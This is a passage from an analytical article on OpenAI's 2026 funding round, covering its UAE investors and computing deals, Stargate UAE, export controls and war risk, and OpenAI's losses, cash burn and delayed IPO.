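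OpenAI probably timed the round to finish before Anthropic's listing. According to EconoTimes, some investors saw the rush as an attempt to secure money that might otherwise go to Anthropic, and the likely comparison of the two companies' finances added to the pressure. With more time, OpenAI could have waited for a buyer at $1.4 trillion. But Anthropic published its prospectus four days after the price cut, so OpenAI would have been seeking that price from investors who could read Anthropic's detailed accounts and almost none of OpenAI's.

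## The investors and the UAE's offer of computing power

Funds from the UAE are probably the largest backers of OpenAI's round, and the UAE may also supply the company with computing power. According to Dina, one person told CNBC that OpenAI was negotiating a deal in October for more computing capacity there alongside the funding.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, has an interest in both deals. He chairs MGX, the best known of the UAE funds. He also controls G42, the AI company leading the construction of Stargate UAE, a group of Abu Dhabi data centers in which OpenAI is a partner. OpenAI may therefore be negotiating the prices of both its shares and its computing power with people who answer to him.

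### Which investors have joined

The investors' names come from anonymous sources. Most firms were still in talks when newsrooms named them in October. The November reports came out around the first close and are better evidence that a firm invested.

| Investor | October reports | November reports | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE funds, including MGX | in talks, then co-leading | in the round | up to $10 billion, later "billions" |
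| Coatue | co-leading, or in talks to | in the first close | hundreds of millions |
| T. Rowe Price | – | in the first close | – |
| SoftBank | – | in the round | hundreds of millions |
| Andreessen Horowitz | in talks | in the round | – |
| Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund | – | in the round | – |
| BlackRock | in talks | not named | – |
| Thrive Capital, University of California endowment | in talks | not named | – |

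The evidence is strongest for SoftBank and MGX, because Bloomberg and Reuters each had sources for their involvement. According to 凤凰网, however, Bloomberg mentioned a group of UAE investors and did not name MGX. Only Bloomberg reported that the other firms had joined. They include three American venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Founders Fund, and it is unclear whether these three had paid by November 6.

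The best clue to the amounts is a short item 钛媒体 published that day, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*. It cites a report from an unnamed outlet that the UAE group had promised billions of dollars and would be the largest investor, and that SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investing hundreds of millions.

If those figures are right, SoftBank and Coatue together supplied less than $2 billion of the first $11 billion. Even if T. Rowe Price, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz each paid a hypothetical $1 billion, which would be a large amount for a venture capital firm, more than $5 billion would still have come from someone else. Either the UAE group had paid most of its money by November 6, or OpenAI has other large, unnamed investors. The first seems more likely, and if so, OpenAI can't count on the UAE for most of the missing $9 billion.

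Coatue apparently put in less than a tenth of the first close, which is surprisingly little for a firm that CNBC described as co-leading the round. A lead investor does not have to be the largest buyer, but other investors find a price more convincing when the firm that negotiated it has a lot of money at stake.

T. Rowe Price may eventually provide a better check on the price. US mutual funds have to publish their holdings and the value they place on each one. If T. Rowe Price put OpenAI shares in its mutual funds, their filings will show whether it still values the company at $1.25 trillion a few months later.

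Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank dominated the previous round. Amazon and Nvidia do not appear in the November lists, and even a $900 million investment by SoftBank would be only 3% of what it committed in February. All three may already own as much of OpenAI as they want. OpenAI still had to find other investors with very large sums, which made the UAE's money more important.

In October, BlackRock discussed investing alongside the UAE group, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI洽谈300亿美元融资，阿联酋基金、贝莱德入局磋商* (2026). By November, reports no longer named BlackRock, and they do not explain why. It may have declined, it may be waiting for the second part of the round, or Bloomberg's and Reuters' sources may not have mentioned it. Leaked lists are rarely complete, and two other firms from the October talks are also missing.

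BlackRock can also profit from AI without buying OpenAI's shares. Stanciuc noted when the talks became public that BlackRock runs a $30 billion AI infrastructure fund with MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia. That fund can earn money from data centers whichever AI company uses them.

### MGX and its earlier investments in OpenAI

Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and richest emirate, set up MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI. Its founding partners were G42 and Mubadala, a sovereign fund (an investment fund that a state owns or controls).

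MGX first invested in OpenAI in the October 2024 round. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in funding Stargate, their project to build data centers in the United States. In October 2025 it bought shares from OpenAI's staff, along with other investors, and in March 2026 it co-led the last part of the $122 billion round. MGX has not published what it paid each time, so outsiders can't work out how much of OpenAI it owns.

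MGX also owns stakes in two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2026, MGX, Coatue and Founders Fund helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic. An investor with stakes in several competitors can make money whichever one wins, and does not need to rescue any one of them.

MGX used to invest only Abu Dhabi's money, but by June it had raised close to $50 billion for AI investments and had turned to outside investors, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). Those investors want a good return, which gives MGX a reason to refuse a high price even when Abu Dhabi wants good relations with the company selling the shares.

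The $10 billion reported in early October was the maximum for several UAE funds combined, and only MGX has been publicly named. If MGX had paid all of it, it would have spent a fifth of the $50 billion. In a $20 billion round, $10 billion buys 0.79% of OpenAI.

### Why a $10 billion check brings bargaining power

Few investors can put $10 billion into a single private company. Founders Fund raised $4.6 billion in 2025 for a fund that invests in older, larger startups. A fund of that size with a 15% limit on any one company can invest at most $690 million in OpenAI. OpenAI would need about fifteen such funds to raise $10 billion, and some of them would already own its shares or prefer Anthropic.

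Suppose OpenAI wants $20 billion and has found $10 billion. A fund that offers the remaining $10 billion can ask for a lower price, better share terms or a separate contract, because OpenAI would raise only half its target without it. If a fund offers $500 million, it has little influence over the price because OpenAI can do without the money.

Losing such an investor could also drive away others. At the end of October, OpenAI still expected UAE backers to anchor the round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026). An anchor investor commits a large amount early, which reassures others that the round will succeed. If it withdraws, they may wonder whether it found a problem.

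The same few firms also invest together repeatedly. In August, MGX, Coatue and T. Rowe Price all invested in the data company Databricks, which raised $5 billion at a valuation of $190 billion (Combs, 2026, *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round*). There is no evidence that they agreed on what to pay for OpenAI, but it is harder to make investors compete with one another when they regularly work together.

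OpenAI also has some bargaining power. The UAE wants to become a center for AI, and it can hardly do that without American chips and well-known American customers. OpenAI is already a partner in the UAE's largest AI project, and replacing it with Anthropic or xAI would take time. The UAE funds could easily have declined to buy shares, but the UAE government probably did not want to lose OpenAI as a partner.

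### Was the computing deal signed?

Much less is known about the computing deal than about the funding. According to 凤凰网, CNBC's only source for it described a commercial agreement to secure more computing power from the UAE. The reports don't give the deal's size, price or location. They also don't say whether the UAE investors made their money conditional on it or the two sets of talks merely coincided.

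If the deals are connected, the $1.25 trillion valuation is weaker evidence of what the UAE funds think OpenAI is worth. Suppose a UAE fund values OpenAI at $1.1 trillion but invests $5 billion at $1.25 trillion. It receives shares it considers worth $4.4 billion, so it overpays by $600 million. If a related company then earns $1 billion from selling OpenAI computing power, the state is still better off. MGX's outside investors would have good reason to object, because they would bear part of the $600 million loss and get none of the profit from the data centers.

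Nvidia's investment works similarly, because OpenAI spends part of the money on Nvidia's chips. The UAE's position would differ because a data center contract usually runs for many years, whereas a chip buyer can move its next order to another manufacturer fairly quickly.

On November 2, four days before the first close, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. They cover the use of OpenAI's products for tasks such as handling permits and Mubadala's investments, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) likewise describes agreements on energy, investment and public services. None of the four appears to be the computing deal, in which Abu Dhabi would be OpenAI's supplier rather than its customer.

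Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, attended the signing, according to the state news agency's report in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The date may have had little to do with the funding round, because Abu Dhabi was hosting Adipec, a large energy conference, that week. Still, Mubadala helped found MGX and also plans to use OpenAI's products, so Abu Dhabi's ties to the company go well beyond owning shares.

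By early December, no contract between OpenAI and the UAE for more computing capacity had become public. The talks may have continued, failed, or led to an unannounced contract. The single CNBC source is good evidence that the two sides were negotiating in October, but it does not cover later events.

### Stargate UAE and its American chips

Any new deal would probably build on Stargate UAE. President Donald Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of its site in May 2025. The UAE planned a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest outside the United States, with G42 leading a group of American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus, and OpenAI's partners in it are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

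The first gigawatt costs $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That is as much as OpenAI originally hoped to raise in the whole round. At that price, the UAE funds' $10 billion would pay for a third of a gigawatt. OpenAI therefore has good reason to rent capacity from someone who has already paid for the buildings, even though it will owe rent for years.

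Construction began in 2025, and G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE, by the end of 2026. That part was apparently still not running in late October, when EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) described it as expected to operate before the end of the year. The other 4 gigawatts of the campus are further off.

The UAE can provide land, buildings and electricity, but it needs Washington's permission to get the most advanced chips. Since 2023 American companies have needed a Commerce Department license to export such chips there, and the two governments' 2025 agreement did not remove this requirement. In return for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, The Straits Times reported.

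In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each processor needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 35,000 processors need about 70 megawatts. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, so if the department was counting modules, the total is about 140 megawatts. Either way, the chips in this one approval would not use all of the first 200 megawatts. A gigawatt would take around 500,000 processors.

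The department may have approved many more chips since then, either for G42 or for American companies at the site. It does not normally publish individual licenses, so outsiders can't check. If OpenAI signs a contract for more capacity in the UAE, the chips will probably need further licenses. A promise of 2 gigawatts would be worth much less if the department had approved chips for only half a gigawatt.

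### Arguments about Gulf money

The best argument for taking Gulf money is the amount available. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025. He wrote that investors in the Middle East had $100 billion or more available and that staying at the forefront of AI would be much harder without them.

Amodei's memo also gives an argument against taking the money. A government that may invest in the next round has "soft power" over a company even if it never makes an explicit demand, because the company may need money again and becomes reluctant to refuse requests. Amodei thought Anthropic could manage this by accepting purely financial investments and refusing to build large data centers in the region as part of the deal.

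OpenAI is doing nearly the opposite by seeking both money and computing power from the same country. Amodei runs a competitor and had an obvious interest in making Anthropic's approach look more careful than OpenAI's, but the argument still makes sense. The autumn round fits it well, because OpenAI needed billions at short notice and few other investors were willing to provide them.

The UAE's small stake only partly answers concerns about its influence. A fund that owns 1% of a company can't normally tell it what to do, and investors' voting rights at OpenAI are a separate question. But the soft power Amodei described comes from the prospect of the next investment, so it could be strongest when OpenAI is short of money, even if the fund owns very few shares.

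Critics also worry about Gulf influence over the American officials who grant the chip licenses. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued that this gave the Trump family a financial interest in dealing favorably with the UAE. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the payment influenced a license, but if Warren's suspicion gains support, a later administration or Congress may more closely scrutinize licenses that OpenAI depends on.

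### Arguments about Gulf data centers

The main fear about American chips in the Gulf is that they will end up helping China. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer objected in May 2025 that it was unclear how the Gulf states would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. G42 had itself used Chinese equipment until it agreed to remove it, around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Senators were still concerned in December 2026, when they questioned Nvidia's chief executive about suspected chip diversion.

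David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied in 2025 that the chips sit in two-ton server racks about eight feet tall, so an inspector can count them. This is a good answer to the fear of physical smuggling from a site as large as Stargate UAE. It does not address remote access, because a Chinese company can rent computing time in Abu Dhabi without moving the chips.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a better answer to that problem when he said that American companies would operate the data centers and that the agreement included guarantees against diversion. An American operator can check who its customers are, and it risks punishment at home if it breaks the rules. His answer is less convincing for chips that G42 buys and runs itself.

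Sacks also argued that if the United States refused to supply its allies, they would turn to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and American companies would lose customers while China gained influence. This argument was weak in 2025 because Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia in the UAE. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. The UAE was discussing imports of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The argument gets stronger as Chinese production grows.

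The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argued that the city was showing how advanced technology and reliable government could strengthen each other. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE would be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced AI models. Ellison is not a neutral judge, because Oracle is a partner in the project.

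The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both presented themselves to AI companies as having land and plentiful energy, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The land is available, but supplying the electricity will take a lot of work. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. If the campus's 5 gigawatts is a quarter of demand, the country now uses about 20 gigawatts on average. The UAE would have to expand its power supply by about 25% for this one campus, on top of any other growth.

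A company that relies heavily on one country gives that country's government a way to put pressure on it. OpenAI does not yet rely on the UAE that heavily. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, once complete, would equal a fifth of the 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems that OpenAI arranged to use in February, and UAE customers will need part of it. If OpenAI used the full 5-gigawatt campus, that capacity would be much harder to replace.

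The UAE would also lose by using that pressure. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, wants to turn AI services into an export business, EconoTimes reported, and foreign customers would be reluctant to buy them from a country that had cut off its best-known client. OpenAI could move to Saudi Arabia, where the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. But moving there would not protect it from war with Iran, the greatest physical danger to data centers in the region.

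After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American troops. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

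The UAE has been quietly changing its plans since then, six people told Reuters. Four of them said that a network of data centers across the country would probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus. Officials are considering underground buildings and air defenses against missiles and drones, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. They expect to build the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi largely as planned, with extra protection.

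G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress". Both statements could be true of the first gigawatt even if the rest of the campus changes completely. Daniel Benaim, a former US State Department official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had promoted themselves as safe places to invest. He considers stronger protection essential and expects every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk.

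Spreading the data centers out would make it harder for a single attack to disable them all, but it would also make them less useful for training one very large model, which works best when huge numbers of chips sit close together. Smaller sites can still answer ChatGPT users' questions well, and if one site fails, OpenAI can send those requests to another country where it has spare capacity.

Protection also costs money, and the UAE appeals to customers mainly because it can offer a lot of capacity at a reasonable price. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would add to construction costs or how long they would delay the project. If G42 passes the extra cost on to its customers, OpenAI would pay for part of the air defenses through its rent.

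## What OpenAI spends and what the new money pays for

OpenAI's largest cost is computing power, most of which it rents. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and costs of almost $21 billion, not counting the shares it gave to staff. At that rate, the $11 billion it raised in November covers one quarter's loss. But OpenAI said it already had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so its reason for asking investors for another $20 to $30 billion is unclear.

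### Where the money went in 2025

The most reliable figures are for 2025, because auditors checked them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron 2026) published them first, and the *Financial Times* independently verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It made this loss even though its revenue beat its own target of $10 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*).

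OpenAI spent $19.18 billion, or 56% of the total, on research and development, which includes training new models, and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*. That leaves about $9.1 billion for administration, running the models for customers, and everything else.

Half of this spending went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power and owns part of it. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, including $10.59 billion for research and $6.05 billion for supplying what customers buy. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million.

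The $6.05 billion equals 46% of OpenAI's revenue. That left at most 54 cents of each dollar of sales for research, marketing and administration, and less if OpenAI also paid other suppliers to run its models. The full cost of running the models may be higher still if OpenAI records some of the cost of answering free users as marketing, as companies with free products sometimes do.

Without any research, OpenAI would have lost only about $1.7 billion in 2025, so one could argue that its existing products nearly pay for themselves and that the rest of the loss is an investment. OpenAI has to keep making that investment because its customers can easily move to a rival with a better model.

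After the payments to Microsoft, $8.6 billion of the research budget remained for researchers' pay, data and computing from other suppliers. The published figures don't show how much of that went to pay.

(Zitron's headline refers to the net loss, which rose from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.5 billion. It includes $41.55 billion of paper losses connected with OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, mostly because investors' rights to convert their stakes into shares had become more valuable. Other gains must have offset part of this. OpenAI did not spend the $41.55 billion on anything.)

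### A better margin and a larger loss

OpenAI's costs have grown greatly since then. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarizes documents on the third quarter that the *Wall Street Journal* saw. The costs in the table are revenue plus the loss.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | +$3.3 billion |
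| Adjusted costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion | +$4.1 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | -150% | -109% | +41 points |

The margin is the profit or loss divided by revenue, so a margin of -150% on $6.7 billion of revenue is a loss of about $10 billion, and -109% on $10 billion is a loss of $10.9 billion. Revenue grew by 49% while the loss grew by 8%, so OpenAI lost less on each dollar of sales.

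Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 in additional costs. If that ratio continued, the loss in dollars would grow every quarter, even as the margin improved toward -24%. Growth can reduce the loss only if costs rise by less than revenue. A single quarter can't establish a pattern, because research costs jump when OpenAI trains a large model.

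"Adjusted" means OpenAI leaves out the shares it gives staff as pay. These cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion, the same figure the *Financial Times* reported three weeks later, and the margin to -135%. The audited 2025 figures give a margin of -160%, so it has improved on this measure too.

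Companies exclude stock pay because they don't pay it in cash. It is still a cost, since every new share dilutes the existing owners, and OpenAI sometimes buys the shares back for cash later, as it did in August.

The adjustment turned Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million into a profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of +15%. OpenAI has a large loss with or without the adjustment. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's loss in that quarter alone was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

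### Why cash burn can be smaller or larger than the loss

An operating loss is the amount by which a period's costs exceed its revenue, regardless of when the money changes hands. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's payments exceed its receipts. When a customer pays for a year of ChatGPT in advance, OpenAI receives all the cash at once but records the revenue month by month. The early payment reduces cash burn at first, as does a supplier letting OpenAI pay later.

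Building a data center, by contrast, reduces OpenAI's cash faster than it adds to the operating loss. If OpenAI pays $20 billion for one and spreads the cost over ten years in its accounts, its cash falls by $20 billion immediately, but its operating loss rises by $2 billion a year.

Operating loss and cash flow can differ widely. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million but a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. OpenAI burned $8 billion in cash in 2025, well under half of its operating loss.

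That advantage has disappeared this year. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter and now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to figures relayed in 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). That leaves $41.3 billion for the other three quarters, an average of $13.8 billion each. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss averaged $10.5 billion in the second and third quarters, so its cash burn is probably now larger than its adjusted loss.

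The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported the projection, citing sources who said spending had accelerated sharply in the second half. In February OpenAI had expected to burn $25 billion. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to large computing contracts and hardware, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device. Companies often have to pay for hardware and new data centers before these produce any revenue, which could explain why cash burn overtook the adjusted loss. Some bills from 2025 may also have come due.

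In July OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. If the July projection still assumed $25 billion for 2026, the new figure adds $20 billion, which brings the total to $298 billion and cancels most of the reduction.

### Four figures for computing

OpenAI's computing costs appear in the press as about $600 billion, $665 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion. They measure different things.

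| First public in 2026 | Amount | What it describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $600 billion | target for computing by 2030 | what OpenAI told investors, via CNBC |
| June | $665 billion | contracts to buy or rent | financial statements, via The Information |
| July | $750 billion | projected computing costs by 2030 | one unnamed person |
| September | $856 billion | computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | July presentation, via the *Financial Times* |

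The $665 billion figure covers contracts, while the other three figures are plans. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) attributes it to financial statements that The Information reviewed. Deutscher dates the figure to July, but Dina had already reported it on June 22. It is consistent with the lower target of $600 billion if some of the contracts run beyond 2030.

*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) had already described the $750 billion in July as a projection, 25% above February's target. The figure came from one person familiar with the matter, according to 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026). The *Journal* used it in December, and 박 relayed it as the value of OpenAI's computing commitments. The increase from $665 billion to $750 billion therefore does not show that OpenAI signed $85 billion of new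 contracts between summer and December.

The highest figure, $856 billion, comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warned that this figure may cover more than February's target, because it includes "infrastructure" as well as computing. The $750 billion figure also dates from July, so a wider definition probably explains at least part of the difference between the two.

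Stan explains that OpenAI's planned costs could rise while its projected cash burn fell because partners finance much of the construction. Partners do finance many of the projects, but the plan could also work if OpenAI paid for everything itself and its sales grew fast enough. OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030, which adds up to roughly $880 billion over the five years if growth is steady from 2027 to 2030. With the $278 billion of projected cash burn, it could spend almost $1.16 trillion, enough for $856 billion of computing and about $300 billion of other costs.

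On these numbers, customers supply three quarters of the money, and investors and lenders supply the rest. If revenue were a third lower and OpenAI didn't cut spending, it would need about $290 billion more from investors and lenders, more than doubling the amount they supply.

### Which bills OpenAI could avoid

OpenAI could most easily cut the spending it has planned but not contracted. If all $665 billion of contracted spending falls before 2030, that leaves $85 billion of the projected $750 billion uncommitted, and more if some contracts run longer. OpenAI has since made further agreements, which may have reduced that amount.

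The contracts are harder to escape. They are mostly long-term deals to rent data centers and chips from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and joint ventures such as Stargate. Companies normally list a purchase commitment in their accounts when they are legally bound to it, but a binding contract may still let OpenAI leave for a fee or postpone delivery instead of paying in full for computers it doesn't use. OpenAI has not published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $665 billion it could cancel. Oracle's $300 billion contract alone would be 45% of the total, so the answer depends heavily on that contract's exit terms.

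Hardly any of this appears as debt. At the end of March, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. Under US accounting rules, a tenant generally records a lease on its balance sheet only when it can start using the property, and most of these data centers don't exist yet. As they open, more of the obligations will appear in OpenAI's accounts, even if it signs no new contracts.

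When a partner pays for construction, it usually builds the data center with its own or borrowed money and recovers the cost through the rent it charges OpenAI. OpenAI still pays, but over a longer period, and the partner carries the risk that OpenAI won't be able to.

In Ohio, for example, Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of a project with as much as $105 billion, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. OpenAI secured up to about 8 gigawatts there, and the first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028. Nvidia's support presumably makes the project easier to finance, since lenders don't have to rely on OpenAI alone. OpenAI may also be able to take less than the full 8 gigawatts, since it secured "up to" that amount.

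OpenAI has begun to take on more construction itself. In July it committed $20 billion to a data center in Georgia, Eastmoney reported, as part of a revived plan to control more of its own capacity. Its capital spending in the first quarter was only $46 million. Owning a data center can be cheaper than renting one for many years, but OpenAI needs the money sooner.

### Is the $130 billion all cash?

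박 reported, citing the *Journal*, that OpenAI put its cash at more than $130 billion at the end of September. 金融界, citing *The Information*, put it at more than $100 billion on the same date. Both can be true, but a reporter who knew the $130 billion figure would be unlikely to write "more than $100 billion".

It is hard to explain $130 billion in cash from the money OpenAI is known to have received. At the end of 2025 it had just over $50 billion in assets, about half of it in cash. Investors promised $122 billion in the March round, but Amazon attached conditions to $35 billion of that, so at most $87 billion could have arrived unconditionally. Adding that to the year-end cash gives about $112 billion, before subtracting nine months of spending.

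If OpenAI had burned $25 billion by the end of September, a little over half of what it expects for the year, it would have about $80 billion left after the $7 billion buyback of staff shares. It could have $100 billion if some of its other assets at the start of the year were investments it could easily sell.

Reaching $130 billion takes another $30 billion, close to Amazon's conditional $35 billion. OpenAI may have reached the technological milestone that released Amazon's money, or the $130 billion may include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. OpenAI may also have borrowed money. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations. The $11 billion from the new round can't explain the difference because it arrived in November.

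OpenAI can use the extra $30 billion to pay Oracle if it consists of government bonds that OpenAI can sell within days, but not if it consists of promises.

### How long the money lasts

At the third quarter's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, $130 billion would cover almost twelve quarters, or three years, of losses. The table repeats this calculation for smaller sums and for a quarterly cash burn of $13.8 billion, the average implied by OpenAI's forecast for the last three quarters of 2026.

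| Money available | At $10.9 billion a quarter | At $13.8 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | 3.0 years | 2.4 years |
| $100 billion | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| $30 billion (original target for the round) | 8 months | 6.5 months |
| $20 billion (reduced target) | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| $11 billion (first close) | 3 months | 2.5 months |

The three-year estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that OpenAI's spending will not rise above its third-quarter rate, while its contracts require it to pay for more data centers each year. Some of the $130 billion also may not be cash.

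OpenAI's own forecasts give a better estimate of when the money will run out. If it had $100 billion in September, received $11 billion in November and burns about $14 billion in the fourth quarter, it will start 2027 with $97 billion. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, which would leave $57 billion. Its July projection was that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. Subtracting the burn for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the money would run out in late 2028. If OpenAI started with $130 billion instead of $100 billion, it would last until the spring of 2029.

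Those dates depend on revenue tripling next year. With $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn, OpenAI would spend roughly $145 billion in 2027. If revenue reached only $75 billion and spending stayed the same, the company would burn $70 billion and finish the year with $27 billion. If revenue stayed at November's rate of $50 billion a year, the company would burn $95 billion and have almost nothing left.

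The last case is deliberately harsh. OpenAI would need fewer computers if it had fewer customers than planned, and it would surely cut research before running out of cash. But the more computing power it has already contracted for, the less spending it can cut, so new commitments shorten the runway even before the first payment is due.

### Did OpenAI need to raise more?

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it raised money because it could. According to CNBC, investors made the first offers, and selling 1 or 2% of the company dilutes the existing owners only slightly. Raising money with two years of cash left also makes sense, because a company that waits until it is nearly broke gets much worse terms.

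OpenAI's third-quarter figures support its claim that demand was real, and they gave Sarah Friar evidence to cite when she defended the demand for AI in November. Revenue jumped because customers took up newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had nearly 100 million paying users. They made up 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, slightly more than in the previous quarter.

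OpenAI needs more outside money as demand grows, because it spends $1.24 to gain a dollar of revenue. It also cut prices to win some of that business. In February, OpenAI wrote that meeting demand required "compute, distribution, and capital".

As the round went on, OpenAI also acted less like a company raising money opportunistically. A seller that doesn't need the money can refuse a low offer or stop early, but OpenAI lowered its price, reduced its target and then gave investors more time when it already had $11 billion. This doesn't prove that it needed the money, because abandoning the round halfway would have looked bad before an IPO. But by December the money had become useful insurance. By its own forecasts, OpenAI could pay its bills through 2027 without the round, but those forecasts assumed growth that it had just failed to deliver.

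Investors had other reasons to worry about OpenAI's finances. Dina reported on December 2 that the company plans to borrow to pay for its growth but has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, and many insurers and pension funds can buy few unrated bonds.

Selling shares helps with this, because shareholders lose their money before lenders do. An extra $20 billion from shareholders could make lenders more comfortable even if OpenAI left it in the bank. But a lender who reads that OpenAI can't find buyers for 1.6% of its shares may ask for a higher interest rate.

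Some investors think Anthropic is a much better business. One who owns shares in both companies told the *Financial Times*, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." At the time, OpenAI's valuation was about 11% below Anthropic's market value of $1.4 trillion. The complaint is understandable, since OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic lost $567 million.

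Hess was also concerned that OpenAI is investing too much in computing. In that case, more money could do harm by letting the company postpone cuts. But if customers return in 2027, OpenAI will need the capacity, and cutting early would have lost it business.

The Information reported in December that OpenAI's faster cash burn may already be forcing it to choose between its businesses. By November, OpenAI had dropped some projects, including a video app, and put more money into Codex. Limiting free use of ChatGPT would save computing power too, but free users are also the audience for its ads.

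## Why the stock market listing moved to 2027

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted draft paperwork for an IPO. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing AI safety. Safety concerns may have settled the decision, but they were not the original reason for the delay. Newspapers had reported in June that the company was leaning toward 2027, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, seems to have preferred that year from the start.

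### From a secret draft to the first day of trading

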